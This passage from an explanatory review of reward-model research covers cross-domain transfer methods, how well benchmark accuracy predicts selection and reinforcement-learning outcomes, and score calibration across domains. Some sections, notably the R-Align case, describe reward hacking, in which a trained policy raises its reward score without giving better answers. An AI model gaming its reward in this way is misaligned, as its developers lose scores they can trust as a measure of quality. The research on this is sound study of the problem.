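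loss = L_preference + λ [ D(x, yₐ) + D(x, y_b) ]

A large λ keeps the vectors close to the original backbone but limits how much the model can learn from the preferences. Le and colleagues tried three values of λ, and the smallest, 0.0001, worked best.

Anchoring was tested on student models that learned from a weaker teacher's labels and then judged other datasets with the same aim. It was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other methods. This count overstates the evidence, because two of the three measures are identical whenever the student is at least as accurate as its teacher on the source data. Across the 24 combinations of source and target datasets, the average transfer gain was 3.4 points with anchoring and 2.4 with plain training. Anchoring added 2.0 points for Llama models judging helpfulness but almost nothing for Qwen models judging harmlessness.

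Anchoring can also hurt performance. The anchored Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 2.6 points below its teacher on Anthropic Helpful, while the student trained without anchoring roughly matched the teacher. Changing the strength of the penalty or the layer it applied to didn't remove the problem. Anchoring keeps the backbone's features intact, but it doesn't determine which dataset's standard of helpfulness the model applies.

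Some of the benefit of anchoring comes simply from changing the backbone less. The table compares anchoring with simpler restrictions for the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3.

| Training method (transfer gain in points) | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Stop training early | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Penalize changes to the weights | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| Anchoring | 8.2 | 7.9 |

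Anchoring took about 14% more training time in one representative run and adds no computation when the reward model is used. That is little enough to try it routinely, but Le and colleagues tested it only with a weak teacher's labels. Even with anchoring, students scored an average of 5.5 points lower on new datasets than models trained on those datasets with the original labels.

### Making two domains look alike

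Developers often have plenty of prompts and responses from a new target domain but no labels for them. Wu and Choudhury's DIAL method uses this unlabeled text. It adds two heads to the reward model's backbone. A scoring head learns from labeled pairs in the source domain, and a critic learns to distinguish source text from target text. Training also adjusts the backbone to make the critic's task harder. If the critic can no longer distinguish the domains, the scoring head should give similar scores to similar responses from either one.

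The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of internal vectors. This distance is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, and it can be written as

W(P, Q) = max over f of ( average of f on P − average of f on Q )

where f can be any function whose output changes no faster than its input. The critic plays the role of f. It trains to give source text higher values than target text, with a penalty that limits how fast its output can change. The backbone trains to shrink the resulting gap.

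Wu and Choudhury also prove a bound. If the reward model's score changes at most K times as fast as its input, then

target error ≤ source error + (K/2) W

where W is the distance between the source and target text. This motivates reducing both the source error and the distance, but it assumes that one standard of quality applies in both domains.

They tested DIAL with a 2-billion-parameter backbone. The last column shows a model trained on target labels, which indicates how much improvement was possible.

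| Source → target | Measure | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English → Korean, Thai and Chinese | Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Formal text → noisy internet posts | Accuracy | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Ten labeled safety examples → full dataset | Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Fragments of essays → whole essays | Rank correlation | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

DIAL worked best when the target was a translation of the same kind of material. For essays, where the target task differed most from the source, it recovered only about a seventh of the possible improvement. None of the experiments transferred judgment between chat, code, mathematics and safety.

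DIAL can also match the wrong responses with each other. In Wu and Choudhury's example, the source task is to find a vegetable among fruits and the target task is to find a fruit among vegetables. The model could map fruits onto vegetables and keep the rule "not fruit". The two domains would then look alike, but the rule would be wrong for the target. Refusals could cause a similar mistake between chat and safety. Wu and Choudhury suggest more varied target data and warn that training a backbone against a critic can be unstable.

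### Writing an assessment before scoring

A generative reward model might transfer better than a scalar one because it can use the reasoning ability its backbone already has. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared scalar and generative versions of both outcome and process reward models. It used the same 14 MMLU-Pro fields as VersaPRM and the same backbone within each comparison.

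The generative outcome model writes an assessment of the whole solution and ends with "Yes" or "No". Its score is

P(Yes) / ( P(Yes) + P(No) )

averaged over ten sampled assessments. To obtain training examples, the researchers had another language model write assessments and kept those whose verdict matched the known answer. The generative process model instead gives a verdict on each step and stops at the first mistake it finds.

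When the models selected the best of several solutions, the generative outcome model was the most consistent across the 14 fields. The two scalar models performed about equally, and the generative process model did worst. This held for two other backbones. In mathematics, where humans had labeled the training steps, the scalar process model beat the scalar outcome model, and both generative models did better still. The advantage of scoring steps in mathematics did not carry over to the wider range of fields.

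Lee and colleagues then tested the trained models on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond and on medical and legal exams. The generative outcome model did best on GPQA-Diamond, and both generative models clearly beat the scalar ones on the medical and legal exams. These were new datasets, but MMLU-Pro already covers science, health and law.

In another experiment, scalar models trained on a single field did much worse in that field than versions trained on all 14, while generative models trained on a single field lost little and sometimes improved. Examples from other fields therefore helped the scalar models, although some of the benefit may come from having more training data.

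### Why step scoring did worse outside mathematics

A process reward model has more chances to make a mistake on a long solution. If it wrongly rejects a correct step 3% of the time and its errors are independent, it will accept every step of a correct five-step solution 86% of the time, but only 54% of the time for a correct 20-step solution. Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the errors at each step, a process model's expected squared error in the log of the score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. An outcome model's error has a limit that doesn't depend on length.

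Process models also reject solutions that recover from an error. Their training treats every step after the first mistake as wrong, but a language model can correct a mistake and still reach the right answer. Such solutions made up 15.3% of a human-labeled mathematics test, and process models judged them especially badly. Rejecting a flawed derivation may be right when grading a proof, but it is unhelpful when the aim is to select a correct final answer.

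The table shows how each model's improvement over majority voting varied with the average number of steps in a field's solutions. It also shows how long each model took to score one solution.

| Type of reward model | Correlation between solution length and improvement | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar outcome | 0.32 | 0.0005 |
| Scalar process | −0.06 | 0.0005 |
| Generative outcome | 0.40 | 0.0571 |
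| Generative process | −0.61 | 0.0306 |

The correlation for the scalar process model is close to zero, so across fields, length seems to matter mainly for the generative one. Noisy labels are a more likely problem for the scalar process model, since a language model labeled the steps outside mathematics. When Lee and colleagues reversed some of the human labels in PRM800K, the scalar process model's accuracy fell sharply, while the generative process model was more robust.

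The generative process model had a different problem with its labels. The researchers kept an assessment only if its step verdicts matched the labels up to the first error, and long solutions were less likely to pass this filter. This left 94,156 training examples, compared with 171,780 for the generative outcome model, and the remaining solutions were shorter than those in the test. Fields with a larger mismatch in length tended to improve less. When the researchers refined the labels and relaxed the filter, they kept more examples, but the mismatch and the results changed little, so they did not confirm that fixing the mismatch would help.

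The generative outcome model takes more than 100 times as long per solution as a scalar model. That may be acceptable for checking a medical answer, but it adds a lot of computing time when reinforcement learning requires millions of scores.

### Matching the assessment to the task

The kind of assessment a generative reward model writes also affects its accuracy. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two styles. A broad assessment judges the responses on many criteria, such as clarity and tone, while a deep one first solves the problem and then uses that solution to judge the responses on a few criteria. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 9,000 written assessments, then used reinforcement learning on 21,000 more examples to reward correct verdicts.

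| Style of assessment (accuracy in %) | Preference tasks, written examples only | Correctness tasks, written examples only | Preference tasks, after reinforcement learning | Correctness tasks, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 68.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 76.4 |
| Broad | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Deep | 65.9 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Broad for preference, deep for correctness | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 78.7 |

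Before reinforcement learning, the broad style helped on preference tasks and hurt on correctness tasks, while the deep style did the reverse. Afterward, the deep style matched the broad one on preference tasks and beat it by six points on correctness tasks. So only the broad style had a lasting disadvantage. It can lead the model to mistake a detailed response for a correct one. Training on both styles gave the best results, and the model chose the intended style for 95% of test items, up from 73% before reinforcement learning. All three structured styles used similar numbers of tokens, so longer assessments don't explain the differences. However, the training data already included chat, code, mathematics, safety and instruction following.

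### Curated data, merged weights and gated heads

Broader training data can reduce the need for transfer between domains. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and trained reward models on 26 million of them. In the first stage of selection, people checked labels using search engines and code execution. The researchers then retrieved unlabeled pairs similar to those the current reward model misjudged or was unsure about, adding eight for each misjudged pair and one for each pair judged correctly with 90% confidence. Language models labeled the new pairs, guided by similar human-checked examples. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, reward models and language models filtered the remaining pairs without human help.

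An 8-billion-parameter model trained on this data averaged 79.3% over seven benchmarks, compared with 71.2% for the developers' 27-billion-parameter model from 2024. Their new 0.6-billion-parameter model averaged almost as high as the 2024 model, at 70.9%, but scored 14 points lower on RewardBench 2. The new models also have newer backbones, so the data may not account for all of the improvement. The training pairs came from more than 40 sources, and these results show good coverage of the domains in the data rather than transfer to domains absent from it.

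A small set of selected training pairs can work better than a much larger collection. In 2024 experiments by Liu and colleagues, a Llama reward model scored 92.5% on RewardBench after training on about 80,000 selected pairs, but 86.9% after training on a different collection of 700,000. Most of the difference came from the Chat Hard category, where the scores were 87.3% and 67.3%. Liu and colleagues also tried seven alternatives to the standard Bradley–Terry loss, and none had a higher average score. Some of their training prompts overlapped with RewardBench, but removing most of the overlap slightly raised the average.

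Two other methods from 2024 change the model itself. *DogeRM* averages the weights of a general reward model with those of a language model fine-tuned for a particular domain, such as mathematics. This can add domain knowledge without new preference pairs, but the two models must share an architecture. ArmoRM, the leading open model in the first RewardBench results, scores each response separately on several qualities. A gating network then sets how much each score counts, based on the context.

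Gating doesn't remove every bias. Liu and colleagues found that ArmoRM often scored responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model higher than those from 70-billion-parameter models. They corrected for this by hand when using its scores to select training data. The scores also determined the preferred response in about 60,000 of their 80,000 pairs, so any remaining bias could have passed into the Skywork models.

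### Which tests involved a domain absent from training?

The table shows the least familiar material on which researchers tested each method.

| Method | Least familiar test | Was the domain absent from training? |
|---|---|---|
| Distilling specialists (Su and colleagues) | Chat and writing, after training on mathematics, code and safety | Yes |
| Added text-generation loss (Yang and colleagues) | Other collections of general preferences | No, new datasets only |
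| Representation anchoring (Le and colleagues) | Other datasets with the same aim | No, new datasets only |
| DIAL (Wu and Choudhury) | Other languages, noisy posts and whole essays | No, training included unlabeled target text |
| Generative outcome model (Lee and colleagues) | Science, medical and legal exams | No, new datasets in familiar fields |
| Broad and deep assessments (Zhang and colleagues) | General benchmarks | No |
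| Skywork-Reward-V2 | General benchmarks | No |

Su and colleagues also ran a harder test than the ones on chat and writing. They measured safety accuracy in models trained only on mathematics and code, with no safety pairs. The backbone alone scored 59.9%. Mixing lowered this to 55.7% and RM-OPD to 58.0%. RM-OPD lost less accuracy than mixing, but safety accuracy rose well above the backbone's only when training included safety pairs.

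## Does transfer measured on benchmarks hold when the reward model is used?

Benchmarks test a reward model on fixed sets of responses. In practice, developers use reward models to pick the best of several new responses or to train a language model, called the policy, with reinforcement learning. Benchmark accuracy is a fairly good predictor of how well a reward model picks responses, but a much less reliable predictor of how well it trains a policy. A reward model can score well on benchmarks in a domain and still train a poor policy there.

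### Why guiding a search is harder than ranking pairs

If one in 1,000 responses exploited a flaw in the reward model and outscored every good response, such responses would appear in only 0.2% of random pairs, so pairwise accuracy would hardly change. But one would win best-of-16 selection for 1.6% of prompts, and best-of-1,000 selection for 63%. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because once such a response gets a high score, training leads the policy to produce more like it, including variants unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

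Frick and colleagues saw this effect in best-of-N selection on MBPP-Plus, a set of programming problems. As the number of candidates grew toward 32, many reward models picked worse programs. Choosing from several responses is harder than ranking two even when none of them exploits a flaw in the reward model, as the *RMGAP* results showed.

The harm an error does also depends on the policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze a simplified case with one prompt. If the responses have no features in common, training pushes the policy toward a response y at a rate of

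π(y) · ( r(y) − V )

where π(y) is the probability that the policy writes y, r(y) is its reward, and V is the policy's average reward. Suppose a mediocre response has a probability of 0.5 and a reward of 0.6, the best response has a probability of 0.01 and a reward of 1, and all others have a reward of 0.1. Then V is about 0.36, and the push is 0.12 toward the mediocre response but only 0.006 toward the best one. The policy can get stuck near the mediocre response for a long time. A reward model that mistakenly gave that response a very low score would actually help, while a mistake about a response the policy almost never writes would hardly matter.

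Pairwise accuracy counts all of these mistakes equally. Shang and colleagues designed versions of accuracy that weight errors by their likely harm to a particular policy. These usually predicted the results of reinforcement learning better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was still sometimes weak.

### RewardBench 2 scores and later performance

Malik and colleagues tested both uses. For best-of-N selection, they had the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, code, factual knowledge and other skills. Each of 113 reward models then picked a response. The reward models' average performance across the tests had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. RewardBench 2 has no code domain, but its mathematics score predicted performance especially well in both mathematics and code. Malik and colleagues used a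 fairly weak language model because stronger ones produced too many correct responses for the choice to matter.

They then used 17 reward models to train the same language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Policy after PPO |
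|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu backbone, Tulu data included (9 models) | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu backbone, Skywork data only (2) | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct backbone (3) | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Deliberately poor models (3) | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

A very low benchmark score predicted a poor policy. But among the nine models in the first row, a 19-point difference in benchmark score had almost no effect on the policy. The three Llama-based models had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in selection, yet they barely improved the policy.

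Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between reward model and policy. The Tulu reward models come from the same series of post-trained models as the policy. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct started from the same pretrained model but went through different post-training. A mismatch in prompts also hurt, but less. The PPO prompts came from the Tulu preference data, and the two reward models trained only on Skywork data produced weaker policies.

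In the selection experiment, the Llama-based reward models chose well among responses from the language model that PPO started with, so they could judge its initial output. The problem probably began when training changed that output, although the two experiments also used different prompts. Weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting policy didn't close the gap. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own backbone instead of using the finished model.

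### Other cases where benchmark scores misled

In an older experiment, Frick and colleagues used each of nine leading reward models from 2024 to select preference pairs for training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. They collected 12,190 votes from Chatbot Arena users on the resulting models. The original model was rated 1178. Training with the best reward model raised the rating to 1216, but four of the nine lowered it slightly, including Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest. Among these nine, reward models with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce models with lower ratings.

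A reward model's accuracy on its weakest categories of human preference predicted the ratings better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any domain. This is plausible, but the study covered only nine models, and one of them is a partial exception. InternLM2-7B-Reward was below chance at picking correct programs, yet the policy trained with it ranked third, perhaps because most Arena users weren't checking code.

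*R-Align* (2026) reports a more severe failure with two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. The researchers used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, and rewards rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B, the policy kept improving, but with RRM-32B, its average over general, science, code and instruction-following tests collapsed. The RRM-32B run is an example of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without giving better answers.

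### Training a policy to write code

A reward model's accuracy on code pairs can also poorly predict how well it trains a policy to write code. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepCoder's 24,000 programming problems, changing only the source of the reward. One run used unit tests. The others used the generalist Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the code specialist AceCodeRM-7B, or CodeScaler, which is the Skywork model after further training on code pairs. The last column below shows the average percentage of correct programs on four benchmarks. Best-of-8 selection used programs from a different language model.

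| Reward source | RM-Bench code accuracy (%) | Best-of-8 selection (%) | Policy after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | | | 24.96 |
| Skywork, 8B | 73.6 | 41.17 | 29.33 |
| AceCodeRM, 7B | 66.9 | 40.48 | 33.19 |
| CodeScaler, 1.7B | 73.1 | 38.16 | 35.40 |
| Unit tests | | | 37.01 |
| CodeScaler, 8B | 76.9 | 44.15 | 38.56 |

Skywork scored nearly seven points higher than AceCodeRM on RM-Bench's code pairs and was slightly better at selection, but the policy trained with it scored almost four points lower than the one trained with AceCodeRM. The smallest CodeScaler was the worst of the four reward models at selection, yet the policy trained with it was better than both of those policies. With a 14-billion-parameter policy, the order was the same: 35.08 for Skywork, 38.17 for AceCodeRM, 39.12 for unit tests and 43.35 for CodeScaler.

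Part of Skywork's deficit came from how Zhu and colleagues used it. In the CodeScaler runs, they extracted the program from each response, checked that it was valid Python, and gave a reward of zero if it wasn't. They also transformed the other scores so that every valid program earned more than zero. When they applied the same steps to Skywork, its average rose to about 32.0. This increase closes less than a third of the gap to CodeScaler and leaves Skywork below AceCodeRM, whose policy was apparently trained without these steps.

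Zhu and colleagues then added 20,000 synthetic problems that had no tests. Skywork's run collapsed: responses grew much longer and reward scores dropped rapidly. Its best version before the collapse averaged 30.98. The policy trained with AceCodeRM didn't collapse, but it got steadily worse during training and reached 32.43, while CodeScaler's reached 39.60. Skywork's failure differs from the one in *R-Align* because the reward scores fell along with quality. The policy wasn't successfully exploiting the reward model, so unstable training is a likelier explanation.

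CodeScaler's success should also be interpreted with care, because its preference pairs came from an earlier reinforcement learning run with the same policy model on the same DeepCoder problems. It therefore had both advantages that Malik and colleagues identified, a close match to the policy and familiar prompts. It still beat unit tests on two other collections of problems, by 1.7 and 0.6 points with the smaller policy, though those collections have less reliable tests. Zhu and colleagues credit its graded scores, which give the policy more information than a pass or fail does.

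Graded scores don't have to come from partial credit. When Zhu and colleagues also treated programs that passed more than 70% of their tests as preferred responses, the trained policy's average fell slightly, from 38.56 to 37.94, which they attribute to noisier labels. Another possible reason, suggested by Shang and colleagues' analysis, is that rewarding partly correct answers can hold back a policy that writes them much more often than fully correct ones.

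### Training on chat and improving at mathematics

*Where and What to Reward?* reports much more favourable results for a generalist reward model. Earlier comparisons of chat training with mathematics training usually changed both the prompts and the source of the reward. This study varied them separately, using the same algorithm and number of prompts (5,000) throughout. For mathematics prompts, the reward came from either an automatic check of the final answer or Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Chat prompts have no known answer, so their reward came only from the reward model. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base. MATH500 and AIME test mathematics, HumanEval and MBPP test code, and AlpacaEval 2 compares chat responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

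| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | MBPP | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 44.1 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Automatic check | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 61.1 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 57.6 | 34.3 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 56.4 | 61.2 |

The second and third rows differ only in the reward, and the third and fourth differ only in the prompts. Neither change made much difference in mathematics or on HumanEval. Chat quality depended mostly on using chat prompts and a reward model together.

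The policy's improvement transferred from chat to mathematics. The experiment can't show that the reward model's judgment also transferred between domains, because the reward model had already trained on preference data from many domains, including mathematics and code.

Much of that improvement probably drew on skills the policy already had. The automatic check covers only final answers to mathematics problems, yet training with it raised HumanEval by 24 points, about as much as training with the reward model did. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics, and training on 1,000 chat prompts was enough to bring MATH500 to 76.4 and HumanEval to 83.5. On AIME, the untrained model solved 12.1% of problems with two attempts, slightly more than the chat-trained model solved with one. The gains were much smaller for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained. Chat training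 raised its MATH500 score by 3.6 points and its HumanEval score by 1.8.

Most of the policy's gain on MATH500 came from fewer reasoning errors rather than better formatting. Only 1.8% of the untrained model's responses had formatting mistakes. The reward must also have been at least roughly right to favour better reasoning. The study did not include a run with random rewards, which would show how much of the gain depended on accurate rewards.

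One Skywork model did well in *Where and What to Reward?*, while another did badly in the CodeScaler experiments. This may be because a rough reward is enough to bring out skills the policy already has, while hard programming problems require the reward model to separate correct programs from nearly correct ones. The results for individual benchmarks fit this explanation. In the CodeScaler experiments, training with Skywork produced 48% of the gain from unit tests on LiveCodeBench, but only 24% on the harder CodeForces problems. In *Where and What to Reward?*, automatic checks kept an advantage on AIME, the hardest mathematics test, and on MBPP.

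Both studies also include exceptions to the advice about lineage. A Llama-based reward model with 3 billion parameters and a Qwen-based one with 4 billion trained the Qwen policy about equally well on chat prompts. In the CodeScaler experiments, Skywork shared the policy's Qwen3 lineage but still did worse than AceCodeRM, which has an older Qwen backbone. Lineage evidently matters in some setups, but a shared lineage doesn't guarantee a good result and isn't always necessary for one.

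### Using a narrow reward model outside its domain

The experiments above mostly used reward models on kinds of task covered by their training. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) instead trained policies on preferences from one domain and tested them on another. The three shifts were from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles, from engineering questions to cooking questions, and from cybercrime requests to requests involving violence. None involved mathematics or code, and each was tested in only one direction.

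A reward model trained on Reddit preferences transferred to news summaries to some extent. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained to imitate Reddit summaries, a language model judge preferred its news summaries to human-written ones 36.1% of the time. Reinforcement learning with the reward model raised this to 58.8%. With a second policy, OLMo-3-7B, the gain was only about four percentage points.

Karouzos and colleagues emphasize the gap between a policy's scores on the source domain, Reddit, and the target domain, news. The Llama policy trained with reinforcement learning scored 62.6% on Reddit and 58.8% on news, a gap of 3.8 points. The DPO policy scored 89.9% on Reddit and 58.1% on news, a gap of 31.8 points, which they interpret as over-specialization. But the two policies did about equally well on news. The reinforcement learning policy had a smaller gap because it did worse on Reddit, so the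 gap alone is a poor measure of transfer.

The Llama policy gave safe responses to 39.5% of the violent requests when trained with a reward model based on cybercrime preferences, and to 95.6% with one based on synthetic preferences about violence. This gap is weak evidence of a failure to transfer, because the first reward model hardly helped with cybercrime either. The policy gave safe responses to only 43.9% of cybercrime requests, compared with 38.4% before any training. The second policy had also begun by imitating safe responses from a larger model. For OLMo, that imitation alone produced safe responses to 95.6% of the violent requests, so the second reward model may have contributed little.

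### Scores from different domains need not share a scale

Even a reward model that ranks responses perfectly in every domain can cause trouble when developers compare its scores across domains. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score differences within a prompt, so any constant c(x) added to every response to prompt x cancels out:

[ r(x, y⁺) + c(x) ] − [ r(x, y⁻) + c(x) ] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

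A reward model could add 4 points to every chat response and subtract 1 from every program without changing its pairwise accuracy or any best-of-N choice.

This matters when developers use scores to filter training data from many prompts. Suppose they keep every response that scores above 2. The scores below are invented.

| Response | Score | Above the cut-off of 2? | Score normalized within the prompt |
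|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, good | 5 | Yes | 1.22 |
| Chat, fair | 4 | Yes | 0 |
| Chat, poor | 3 | Yes | −1.22 |
| Code, correct | 1 | No | 1.22 |
| Code, fails one test | −1 | No | 0 |
| Code, doesn't run | −3 | No | −1.22 |

The cut-off keeps the poor chat answer and discards the correct program. The last column avoids this by subtracting the mean score for the prompt and dividing by the standard deviation:

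aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean ) / standard deviation

Adding c(x) to every score for a prompt raises their mean by the same amount, so subtracting the mean removes c(x). Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the difference in spread between the two prompts. A cut-off of 1 now keeps both the good chat answer and the correct program.

Group relative policy optimization, the algorithm used in the CodeScaler experiments, applies this formula to the responses it samples for each prompt. PPO usually subtracts an estimate of the prompt's expected reward, which corrects for c(x) but not for differences in spread. Mixing two sources of reward can therefore still require manual adjustment. Some runs in *Where and What to Reward?* combined automatic checks on mathematics with a reward model on chat, and the researchers divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring the two rewards closer in scale.

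Reward model scores shift between datasets. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) chose, for each of six reward models, the score cut-off that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer, a dataset of rated assistant responses. For five of the models, the same cut-off kept 26 to 35% of the other half but 46 to 60% of HelpSteer2, the dataset's successor. Some of this increase may be justified, since the two datasets have different responses and raters. But on HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64% of the variation in the models' scores and almost none of the variation in human ratings.

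Normalizing can remove useful information, because some prompts have better responses than others. If every answer to a prompt is bad, the least bad one still gets a positive normalized score. If the answers are almost equally good, dividing by a tiny standard deviation makes trivial differences look large. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested the subtraction step alone, subtracting the average score of separately generated responses to the same prompt. All six reward models then selected less helpful responses from HelpSteer, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Their raw scores evidently contained some useful information about which prompts had good responses, even though the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't require it.

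Training on absolute ratings can directly teach a reward model how responses to different prompts compare. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models to match the differences between ratings within each prompt, with or without also matching the prompt's average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the version trained without the average ranked pairs slightly more accurately (76.1% compared with 75.3%). But when each version selected the top 30% of responses across all prompts, the version trained without the average chose responses rated 0.12 points lower. These were general assistant prompts, and putting chat and code on one scale would also require raters to decide when a program and a conversation deserve the same rating.
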